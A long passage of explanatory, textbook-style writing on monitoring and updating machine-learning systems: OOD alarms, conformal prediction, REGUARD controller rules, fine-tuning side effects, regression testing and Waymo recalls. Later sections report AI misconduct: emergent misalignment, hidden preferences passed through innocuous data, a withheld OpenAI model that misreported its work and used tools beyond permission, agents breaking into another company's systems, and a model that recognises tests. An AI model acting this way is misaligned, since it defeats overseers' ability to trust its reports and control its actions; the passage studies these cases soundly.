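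Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, recommend using several complementary monitors and apply the idea to software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks the declared operating conditions, another compares the picture with the training data, and a third looks for abnormal behaviour in the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a version of the third monitor that discards an answer if the network's internal representation lacks the features its final stage relies on. This could flag a picture even if it looks normal and the network gives a confident answer, provided that the researchers have identified those features correctly.

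Developers can measure how often a detector raises false alarms because they have plenty of familiar inputs to test it on. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that developers cannot measure what share of all unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch, because no dataset represents everything outside the tuned range. A simple check of operating conditions can be easier to quantify. In the paper's example, half of all out-of-scope uses of a driving system intended for Germany occur because the car has left the country. The system detects this 99% of the time, so this check alone catches 49.5% of out-of-scope uses.

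### Why most alarms are false

A detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones would be far better than the confidence scores that Li and colleagues tested. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, this detector would produce the following results on 100,000 inputs.

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | 100 | 95 |
| Normal | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are correct. If a detector caught only 40% of OOD inputs and raised the same number of false alarms, 0.8% of its alarms would be correct. The original detector would have to flag fewer than one normal input in 1,000 for half its alarms to be correct.

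The system may also have handled some of the 95 flagged inputs correctly. And if it gets 1% of the normal inputs wrong, it makes 999 errors that the detector was not built to find, about ten times the number of OOD inputs.

A rise in the alarm rate can be more informative than any single alarm. This detector normally flags about 5% of inputs. If snow makes one input in ten OOD, the detector will flag 14%, and about two-thirds of those alarms will be correct. An operator who monitors the rate across a fleet could notice the snow even though each alarm is weak evidence. This works only for shifts that the detector can detect.

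### Conformal prediction

A system can also indicate uncertainty by giving a set of answers instead of one. Conformal prediction chooses the set so that it contains the right answer with a probability the developer sets in advance, such as 90%.

The developer first needs labelled examples that the network did not see in training. For each of these calibration examples, the score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer. With 99 examples, the developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th lowest as the threshold. In general, for n examples and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the kth lowest score, where

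k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

If the threshold is 0.7, the set for a new input includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. A sign reader that assigns a probability of 0.56 to a speed limit of 50, 0.38 to a limit of 80 and 0.06 to a limit of 30 returns a set containing 50 and 80, and the car can then obey the lower limit.

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If we ignore ties, the new input's score, calculated from its unknown right answer, is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The set contains the right answer whenever that rank is 90 or lower, so the probability is 90%. This holds for any network, though a poor one usually produces larger and less useful sets.

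The 90% is an average over all conditions. If 5% of pictures show snow, the sets could omit the right answer for every snowy picture and still reach 90% overall by including it for 94.7% of the others.

A distribution shift breaks the exchangeability assumption behind the 90% guarantee. If the shift affects only 5% of inputs and the rest come from the same source as before, the probability that a set contains the right answer is still at least 95% × 90%, or 85.5%. If the shift affects every input, that probability has no guaranteed minimum. A network that assigns high probability to wrong answers will return small sets that omit the right one, so the sets may look reassuring when the guarantee has failed. If the network's only labels are "cat" and "dog", no set can include "fox".

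Developers can repair the guarantee in some cases. If only the frequency of inputs has changed, they can give more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common. To do this exactly, they need to know how much each kind's frequency has changed, and they cannot give weight to a condition that never occurred in calibration. If the relation between inputs and right answers has changed, they need new labels. Some versions of the method adjust the threshold after each known error, which can keep the long-run error rate near its target but doesn't prevent a run of errors just after a sudden change.

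### Choosing a fallback

After an alarm, a system can abstain, hand the decision to a person or apply a simpler rule. The best choice depends on how long the decision can wait. A program that screens eye photographs can abstain and leave the picture for a doctor. A congestion controller has to keep deciding how fast to send data, so it needs an automatic rule.

Handing over to people works only if enough of them are available, as the backlog of requests in the San Francisco blackout showed. False alarms also take up their time. If 1,000 cars each assess one scene a minute and wrongly flag 5% of the scenes, they will send 50 needless requests a minute, but the 20 staff in the earlier example could answer only 40.

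A fallback also wastes time or does harm when the alarm is false. With the detector in the table, only about one alarm in 54 is correct. Even if each correct alarm prevents an error, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if an error is more than 54 times as bad as the fallback. A missed cancer may well be that much worse than a second look at a photograph. An emergency stop on a motorway is harder to justify, because it may itself cause a crash.

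### REGUARD's rules

Hè and colleagues' program REGUARD searches for scenarios where a network controller does much worse than a known alternative, then uses them to write rules for correcting the controller. It compares the two sets of decisions and marks a state as risky if the regret in the scenario (how much worse the controller does than the alternative) is above a threshold and the alternative does better from that state onwards. REGUARD then labels the needed correction as "back off" or "push harder", or leaves the decision alone if the direction is unclear.

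A second program finds rules that predict these labels from combinations of measurements. It defines each condition in a rule relative to normal traffic, such as a delay above 95% of the usual values. While the controller runs, REGUARD checks the current measurements against the rules and keeps the controller's decision if none matches. For Sage, a matching rule changes the sending rate by a fixed step. For Pensieve and Park, matching rules exclude some options, and REGUARD picks the remaining option that the controller ranks highest.

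One rule concerns Park's tendency to send jobs to a slow server. It applies when a small job arrives, the load is uneven, the slow server has a backlog, and a certain fast server would still have little work after taking the job. Other rules then allow Park to use particular fast servers. An engineer can read these conditions to see why the system overrode Park.

After one round, the rules had removed 85.0% of Pensieve's performance gap, 80.0% of Sage's and 79.1% of Park's in the difficult scenarios. They also slightly improved performance in normal conditions, whereas retraining had made Sage's gap there up to 15 times as large. Hè and colleagues then searched again for failures of the protected controllers and learned new rules from the results. After three rounds, the average gap the search could find for Sage had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%. Checking the rules is also fast enough for Sage,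 which must decide every 10 milliseconds. Its decisions took about half that time with the rules and 41% of it without them.

The rules worked less well on some scenarios from other search methods, removing only 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's on those found by Indago, a program that trains a model to predict failures. REGUARD can learn a correction only where one of its reference methods did better than the controller, so it cannot help when all of them fail. Its rules also use only the controller's current measurements. Hè and colleagues argue that these summarise recent history, but two situations that produce the same measurements and need opposite corrections will trigger the same rule.

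The rules are themselves tuned to the scenarios that REGUARD found and the normal traffic used to set its thresholds. Some of Park's rules refer to individual servers by number, so an operator who replaces a slow server with a fast one may have to generate the rules again.

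## Changing a tuned system without causing new failures

REGUARD's rules correct a controller's decisions without changing its weights. The more obvious repair is fine-tuning, which means training the network further, usually on a small set of new examples. If Sage reacts badly to random packet loss, an engineer could fine-tune it on links that lose packets at random. This may correct the failure, but it can also change how the network behaves in conditions where it already worked.

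### How a repair spreads

If an engineer edits one of Remy's rules, the sender gets new instructions only when its measurements match that rule. A neural network isn't divided this way, because it uses the same weights for every input.

An invented controller with three weights is enough to show the effect. It sets its sending speed, as a percentage of the link's capacity, by the formula

speed = 100 − 40 × delay − 80 × loss

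where delay and loss are each on a scale from 0 to 1. On a link that loses packets at random but has no queue, delay is 0 and loss is 1, so the controller sends at 20% when it should send at 90%. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output. Here it raises the constant and the loss weight by 35 each:

speed = 135 − 40 × delay − 45 × loss

This corrects the failure but changes the speed in every other condition in the table. The last column shows the result when the engineer also requires the speeds on a clear link and in ordinary congestion to stay the same.

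| Condition | Delay | Loss | Before | After repair | After repair with two normal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random loss | 0 | 1 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Clear link | 0 | 0 | 100 | 135 | 100 |
| Ordinary congestion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 92.5 | 40 |
| Long queue, no loss | 1 | 0 | 60 | 95 | −10 |

A short formula gives the side effects of the first repair. Write each condition as a list, x = (1, delay, loss), and let x·z be the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists. If training raises the output for x by c, it changes the output for another condition z by

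c × (x·z) ÷ (x·x)

For ordinary congestion this is 70 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 52.5. A small training step on a neural network follows approximately the same formula, except that the lists contain the output's sensitivity to each weight. The side effect on another input therefore depends on how much that input relies on the same weights as the repaired input. Two inputs can rely on the same weights even if a person sees no connection between them.

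Adding normal examples protects the conditions they represent. In the last column, the controller handles all three of the engineer's examples correctly, but it now stops sending whenever there is a long queue without loss. A real network has far more weights and can satisfy far more requirements at once, but its developers still have to think of including cases like the long queue.

### Sage after retraining

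Hè and colleagues tried this kind of repair on Sage by recording its behaviour in difficult scenarios and training it further on the recordings. In the scenario where Sage had achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, the fine-tuned version recovered only part of the loss, and its throughput on normal benchmarks fell.

They also retrained Pensieve and Park, and tried Genet, a program that generates progressively harder scenarios, with all three controllers. In the worst cases, retraining widened the gap to the best reference in normal conditions by 24% for Pensieve, by 81% for Park and about fifteenfold for Sage. Sage's gap would grow from 1.7% to about 25%, while Park's would grow from 0.3% to about 0.5%, which few operators would notice.

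The experiment may make fine-tuning look worse than it has to be. The fine-tuning data came from five methods of generating unusual scenarios, and the paper does not list normal traffic among them. Mixing in normal traffic might have preserved more of Sage's normal performance. The recordings also contained Sage's own decisions, many of them presumably poor, so they may have included few examples of the right response.

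Separate rules avoid the problem of shared weights, but they can still interfere with each other. A patch added to the old rules might contradict them, so Hè and colleagues relearn the whole set from all the evidence so far after each round of searching.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Sage got worse at the task it was being trained for, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task could change its answers to questions about other subjects. They called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

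*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples of an assistant supplying code with security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available programming model.

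The effect did not appear in two control experiments, one with secure code and one with insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The second control is more informative because its models also learned to write vulnerable code, and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. This suggests that the models that showed the effect had learned something about the kind of assistant that would give a user bad code without saying so.

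A 2025 paper led by Miles Wang, *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, argues that fine-tuning strengthens internal features that represent an undesirable character, and that these features affect answers on every subject. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead argues that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. If erosion were the whole explanation, fine-tuning on secure code should also do some damage, but it did not in Betley and colleagues' experiment.

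A later experiment did find such damage, using a different measure. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general-purpose model, Qwen3-14B, on secure or insecure code from Betley and colleagues' collection. They then gave it 200 prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers and sampled ten answers to each.

| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
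| None | 40.75% |
| 100 harmless instructions, some about safety topics | 41.85% |
| 100 harmless instructions, none about safety | 44.85% |
| Insecure code | 45.40% |
| Secure code | 47.85% |

Secure code did at least as much damage as insecure code. The difference between them is small enough to be chance, since sampling alone can produce a gap of about three percentage points with 2,000 answers per model. Just 100 harmless instructions had nearly the same effect as thousands of examples of insecure code.

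These results are compatible with those of Betley and colleagues, who looked for harmful answers to questions that did not ask for any. The trick prompts test whether a user can push a model into a harmful answer. Fine-tuning of almost any kind may weaken a model's refusals, as the erosion account implies, while only certain data make it give harmful answers that nobody asked for. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents should therefore still repeat the safety tests, but it has less reason to fear a general change in the model's character.

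### Predicting the effect before tuning

Developers may not be able to find such effects by reading the data before they tune. In one procedure, researchers instruct a model to love pandas and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that refers to pandas and fine-tune another model on the remaining lists. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on such data, the share of its answers that named pandas when asked for a favourite animal rose from 13.4% to 30%. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything in the data, even though GPT-4o's instructions explained that data can carry hidden preferences.

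Wang and colleagues tried to predict these changes from the model's activations. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the untuned model on every training example and record each layer's activations at the last token.
2. Average these activations over all the examples, which gives one list, h, for each layer.
3. Ask the untuned model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of h to its activations, a, in every layer: new activations = a + α × h.
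4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour in question.

The weights never change. The idea is that the activations contain weak traces of the hidden preference, mixed with the ordinary content of the data, and that adding the activations repeatedly makes these traces strong enough to affect the answer. α sets the strength of the addition.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B on four datasets, each built to increase one preference.

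| Preference | Before tuning | Predicted | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were close. For Reagan, the predicted direction was right but the size was far off, and for New York even the direction was wrong. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method predicted that 23.2% of answers would name pandas, but after tuning, 63.4% did.

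The size of the predicted rise is a poor guide to the size of the actual rise. The method predicted similar rises for pandas (12.4 percentage points) and Reagan (12.6), but the actual rises were 16.6 and 89. One reason is that h is an average. If a developer trains on the same examples for ten passes instead of one, h stays the same, although the model may change much more. The method also can't use an arbitrarily large α. It predicted a rate of about 20% for Reagan at α = 2, but at α = 3 the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. The highest rate the method can predict therefore depends on the α at which the model breaks down, which has no obvious connection with how much the model will learn.

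Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8. They say in one place that they took the best result, and in another that they took the largest value at which the model remained coherent. A developer could apply the second rule before tuning, but not the first if "best" meant closest to the known outcome.

### What a correct direction is worth

Suppose a company will accept a model that names pandas in up to 30% of its answers. A prediction of 23.2% would lead it to approve the data, but the tuned model would exceed the limit by more than 33 percentage points, so the prediction can't replace a test of the tuned model. If the company instead took any predicted rise as a reason to look more closely, it would examine both the panda data and the Reagan data before using either.

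For that purpose, the method has to distinguish harmful data from harmless data, and the evidence that it can is weak. Wang and colleagues built each of the four datasets to raise a preference, so always predicting a rise would have got three of the four directions right, the same score as the method. The comparison with normal data is a better test. The method flagged none of the normal datasets, but only after the researchers discarded changes below a threshold that they set separately for each model and task.

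The method also failed to predict that tuning Qwen3-14B on the normal data would reduce its preference for New York from 75.8% to 0.8%. Wang and colleagues call the relationship between data, model and behaviour subtle and leave this anomaly to future work. They tested only datasets in which every example carried the bias, and expect mixtures of biased and normal examples to be harder.

For the panda data, the prediction took about 7 minutes on one processor and tuning took 42. Most developers would rather wait the extra 35 minutes and test the actual result. The time saved could be worthwhile for a company that wants to screen hundreds of datasets, or whose model takes weeks to tune. Like any test, the prediction covers only the questions someone asks. A developer who wanted to know how insecure code would affect a model might have measured only the security of its code and never asked it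 a general question.

### Comparing the old version with the new

Developers can't reliably predict the effects of a change, so they have to look for them afterwards. A regression is a change for the worse from one version to the next, and a regression test is a fixed test that developers repeat on every version. Because the test is fixed, a different result comes from the software, apart from any randomness in its output. The tests should cover past failures, ordinary cases and subjects that the change wasn't supposed to affect, such as general questions for a model fine-tuned on code.

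Fixed tests gradually lose their value because developers keep the versions that pass them, which in effect makes the tests part of the tuning. Suppose a faulty version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tries 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Developers therefore also need fresh stress tests, which they build or search for after making the change. Hè and colleagues, for example, ran a new search against each corrected controller. Developers can then add any failures they find to the fixed set.

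Average scores can also hide regressions. Suppose the old version of a program answers 9,500 of 10,000 inputs correctly, and two candidate replacements each answer 9,550 correctly.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Old version wrong, new version right | 60 | 350 |
| Old version right, new version wrong | 10 | 300 |
| Net gain | 50 | 50 |

Candidate B breaks 300 cases that used to work, and users may have built their own procedures around some of them. Finding these failures requires comparing Candidate B with the existing system on the same inputs.

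Testing both versions on the same inputs also makes the comparison more precise. If engineers tested them on separate sets of 10,000 inputs, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 31 right answers, so a gain of 50 would be weak evidence of improvement. On the same inputs, candidate A differs from the old version in only 70 cases. If each change were equally likely to fix an answer or break one, the net difference would typically be about √70, or 8, in either direction, so a gain of 50 is very unlikely to be luck. For candidate B, chance would typically produce a net difference of about √650, or 25, so it is much less certain that the same gain is real.

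To measure the gain, the engineers only need to label the inputs on which the two versions disagree, because where they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong. For candidate A, that means labelling 70 of the 10,000 inputs if each question has just two possible answers. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so testers have to sample each prompt several times to separate a real change from ordinary variation. For a network controller, testers have to run both versions through the same whole scenario, as in REGUARD's comparisons.

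A comparison of two versions also has to use the same settings for both. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model that operates desktop software. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports its results on an internal collection of prompts that tend to cause errors. With little reasoning, the error rate fell from 53.6% for the previous version to 16.7%. With the most reasoning, it fell by 18 percentage points to 4.3%, which implies a rate of about 22% for the previous version. Comparing the previous version with the most reasoning to the new one with little reasoning would have shown an improvement of less than six points.

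### Releasing in stages

Tests before release can't cover everything. Waymo's cars, for example, repeatedly failed in construction zones after an update. A company can limit the harm by giving the new version to a small share of users first. If a service receives 10 million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, one day provides 100,000 trials. If a certain failure doesn't occur that day, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate of about one in 33,000 requests. The full service could still have 300 such failures a day, so the company needs to expand the release in further stages.

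Some failures do not appear at a small scale. In the earlier example, 20 remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 20. Suppose an update makes each car ask for help three times as often. With the update on 1% of the fleet, the total rises only to 20.4 a minute, and every car still gets a quick answer. The queue starts to grow only when more than half the fleet has the update, so a manager who monitored only response times would notice nothing until then. Comparing requests per car would show the threefold increase in the first stage, and the manager could then calculate the load for the whole fleet.

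The new version may also behave differently while most of the computers around it still run the old one. Suppose a company installed, on 1% of its computers, the Remy table that was tuned only alongside copies of itself. The table would mostly compete with other algorithms and do badly, so the results would be a poor guide to how it performs once every computer uses it.

Staged release helps only if engineers can return to the old version. They have to keep it ready to run and make sure it can read any data the new version has written. They should also decide in advance what result will make them revert, because people are tempted to explain away bad figures once a release is under way. Even then, reverting may not be enough, because it does not end a metastable failure that the change has triggered.

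### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after comparing it with its predecessor, the company's flagship model GPT-6 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September and that the reason was internal tests finding that the model did not meet the company's safety standards.

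The new version could complete more difficult tasks without human help, and it showed less of what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is finished. But in a Wall Street Journal interview carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

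Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult. Training that made the model more persistent may have also made it exceed that scope, much as the repair for random loss made the invented controller send too fast elsewhere. This is only a guess, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. Neither Reuters nor Mint gives test scores, so outsiders cannot judge how large the regressions were or how close the model came to passing.

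The decision is good evidence that comparing versions can stop a release, even one with commercial value. The comparison worked because OpenAI already had tests for honesty and for staying within scope. The new version would probably have had a higher overall score for completed tasks.

Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the risk inside the company. Mint notes that many of the known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models never meant for release. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The first test of software that can act on its own should therefore be treated as the first stage of its release, with its own restrictions.

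OpenAI later released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI thus accepted a regression in honest reporting, one of the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. Without scores for both models, nobody outside the company can tell whether this regression was smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's or whether other improvements outweighed it.

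The same report found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, which makes the two models' similar scores harder to interpret. Suppose an old version recognises 50% of tests and a new version recognises 80%. Neither misbehaves when it recognises a test, but otherwise the old version misbehaves 2% of the time and the new one 5%. Each will then misbehave in 1% of tests, but in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, the new version will misbehave two and a half times as often as the old one.

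## Driverless cars and traffic law

OpenAI could decide whether a regression in its model was acceptable. A company that runs cars on public roads has less freedom, because traffic law applies on every occasion. A driver who passes a school bus while its red lights are flashing has broken the law, even after stopping for the last thousand buses. Developers tune driving software to do well across many situations. Better tuning makes violations rarer but gives no reason to expect that they will never happen.

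A large fleet also turns rare breaches into regular ones. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, or about 26 million a year, according to a company statement in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If its cars broke a rule once in a million trips, they would break it about 26 times a year. A person with the same failure rate who made 1,000 trips a year would break it about once in a thousand years, so the police would have no reason to doubt that person's driving.

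### Tesla's rolling stops

Some unlawful driving is easy to predict because engineers programmed it. From October 2020, the test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software had a setting that let the car roll through junctions where every road has a stop sign. The car could cross at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the speed limits were 30 miles per hour or lower, visibility was good enough and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many people drive this way, but the law requires a full stop. In early 2022, after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the setting with a software update.

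Anyone who knew about the setting could predict what the car would do, and switching the setting off solved the problem. In Waymo's recalls, nobody had intended the behaviour, so engineers first had to find its cause and then predict whether a change would stop the behaviour.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stay stopped until a school bus turns off its red lights and retracts its stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on while the arm was still out.

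Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it was required to file with the regulator, NHTSA. The software had recognised the bus and begun to yield. But Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The software sometimes calculated that a yielding car was blocking the bus, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

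That feature already existed, but it began to cause trouble only after a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. That change also unintentionally affected whether the car obeyed a traffic rule. A regression test with a simulated stopped school bus might have revealed this, but only if the bus's behavior made the software calculate that the car was blocking it.

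Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October while analysing a rise in such events. The company installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so its December recall of 3,067 vehicles required no further installation. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer, who complained that five of these violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November reassuring the district about its software updates. Waymo was still installing the correction then, so some of those cars may have had the old software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company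 believed its fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service in school districts.

Waymo's cars nevertheless continued to pass school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 and others like it. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the correction had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished installing the correction.

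The correction may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and about a year has passed since the correction, so most incidents could have come after it even if they had become much less frequent. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and the police can cite only the breaches they learn about.

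The later incidents may also have a different cause. Waymo fixed one cause of its cars driving past stopped buses, but a car could still do so for another reason. Engineers could then truthfully report that they had fixed the first cause, even though a parent at the bus stop would see the same behavior as before.

### Flooded roads

The next recall resulted from a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and kept going.

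An out-of-distribution detector would probably have added little here, because the software had already identified the hazard but responded to it wrongly. Slowing down is sensible for a shallow puddle, and a car that stopped for every puddle on a fast road could cause a crash. The software therefore needed to choose between slowing and stopping, each of which is right in some conditions.

Waymo changed its operating limits the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It then recalled all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles, and on 6 May it told NHTSA that it was still developing a permanent remedy.

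The temporary remedy reduced the operational design domain without improving how the cars drive through water. Its effectiveness depends on how well the company can predict which roads will flood. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The recall concerned only faster roads, so these later failures may have had other causes. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall over another unusual condition, smoke.

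### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and entered active construction zones. Elliot Slade, a passenger in an incident that month, told CBS News that he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that his car sped up.

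Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes for the May incidents: the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If the software does not recognise a row of cones as a closure, it needs better perception, but that will not help if it recognises the closure and steers into it to avoid something else. In that case, the engineers must change its priorities.

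The new software addressed both problems and also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo improved its procedures for avoiding planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver, and Waymo finished updating them on 29 June.

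The company told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The earlier date may refer to driving without passengers.

### November 2026

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on US Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic because of debris on the road. A Waymo car drove past the stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked that route too.

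Waymo changed its operating limits on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes. Three more cars entered construction zones on 9 November, and the company tightened the limits again over the next two days, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The table combines the figures from Waymo's June and November filings.

| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closed freeway lanes or ramps | Waymo's response |
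|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Temporary limits and better information on closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Freeway pause, then new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Tighter operating limits |
| 9 November | 3 | Tighter limits again, then a freeway pause |

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. At least 18 of the 24 entries are from four days. The cars run much the same software, so a closure that confuses one of them is likely to confuse the next one to arrive. The 24 entries may therefore involve only a handful of closures. This also makes a month without an entry weak evidence that a repair worked, since the cars may not have come across such a closure.

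These counts cannot show whether the June software made entries less likely. Waymo's fleet grew between the two filings, and it began offering freeway rides in Austin in September, so its cars may have encountered many more closures in the autumn. To measure the software's effect, an outsider would need to know how many closures the cars encountered and how many they handled correctly.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes a spokesman who said the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The department said the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. The ban will remain until Waymo provides evidence that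 its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo may continue testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The company then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo's only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company is still working on a permanent fix.

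The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction on 8 May, and it stopped correctly at the line. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the way ahead was clear, the car drove off without permission and collided with a vehicle that had been hidden from view. The software had recognised the signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November.

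A test that checked only whether the software recognised the signal, the school bus or the flood would have missed all three failures. In each case, the software identified the important object and the car stopped or slowed, but then it did the wrong thing. To find such failures, testers have to continue each scenario beyond the first correct response.

### What American regulators can do

Traditional traffic enforcement relies on having a driver to ticket. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which alerts the DMV to the violation. The DMV controls the company's permits.

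California's rules also require a company to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and to clear its cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. These time limits are hardest to meet when many cars need help at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. A company with an excellent average response time could still break them during such an emergency.

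The rules let the DMV restrict a permit without suspending it, so it could ban Waymo from freeways while the cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. A narrow restriction inconveniences passengers less than a full suspension, so a regulator may be willing to impose it sooner and on weaker evidence.

The federal government regulates vehicle safety, while states mostly control who may use the roads and how. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve driving software before companies use it. Manufacturers must report any safety defect they find and repair it for free. NHTSA can also investigate a suspected defect, order a recall or, as in the school bus case, examine whether a repair worked.

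For an ordinary carmaker, a recall means writing to owners and repairing their cars. Waymo owns its fleet and can update it remotely, so it can finish the repair before it announces the recall. The public then benefits mainly from the filing, which describes the defect and usually gives dates and numbers of incidents. Without the filings, outsiders would have had to guess why cars drove past school buses they had already recognised.

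Philip Koopman, the safety expert who criticised Waymo's handling of the blackout, thinks this information comes too late. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he asks why the company did not treat its early fixes as recalls, since it later acknowledged the problems as safety defects. He also asks how many other incidents Waymo has handled with quick fixes that the public never heard about. If there are many, the public record understates how often the cars have surprised their developers.

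### Britain's standard of overall competence

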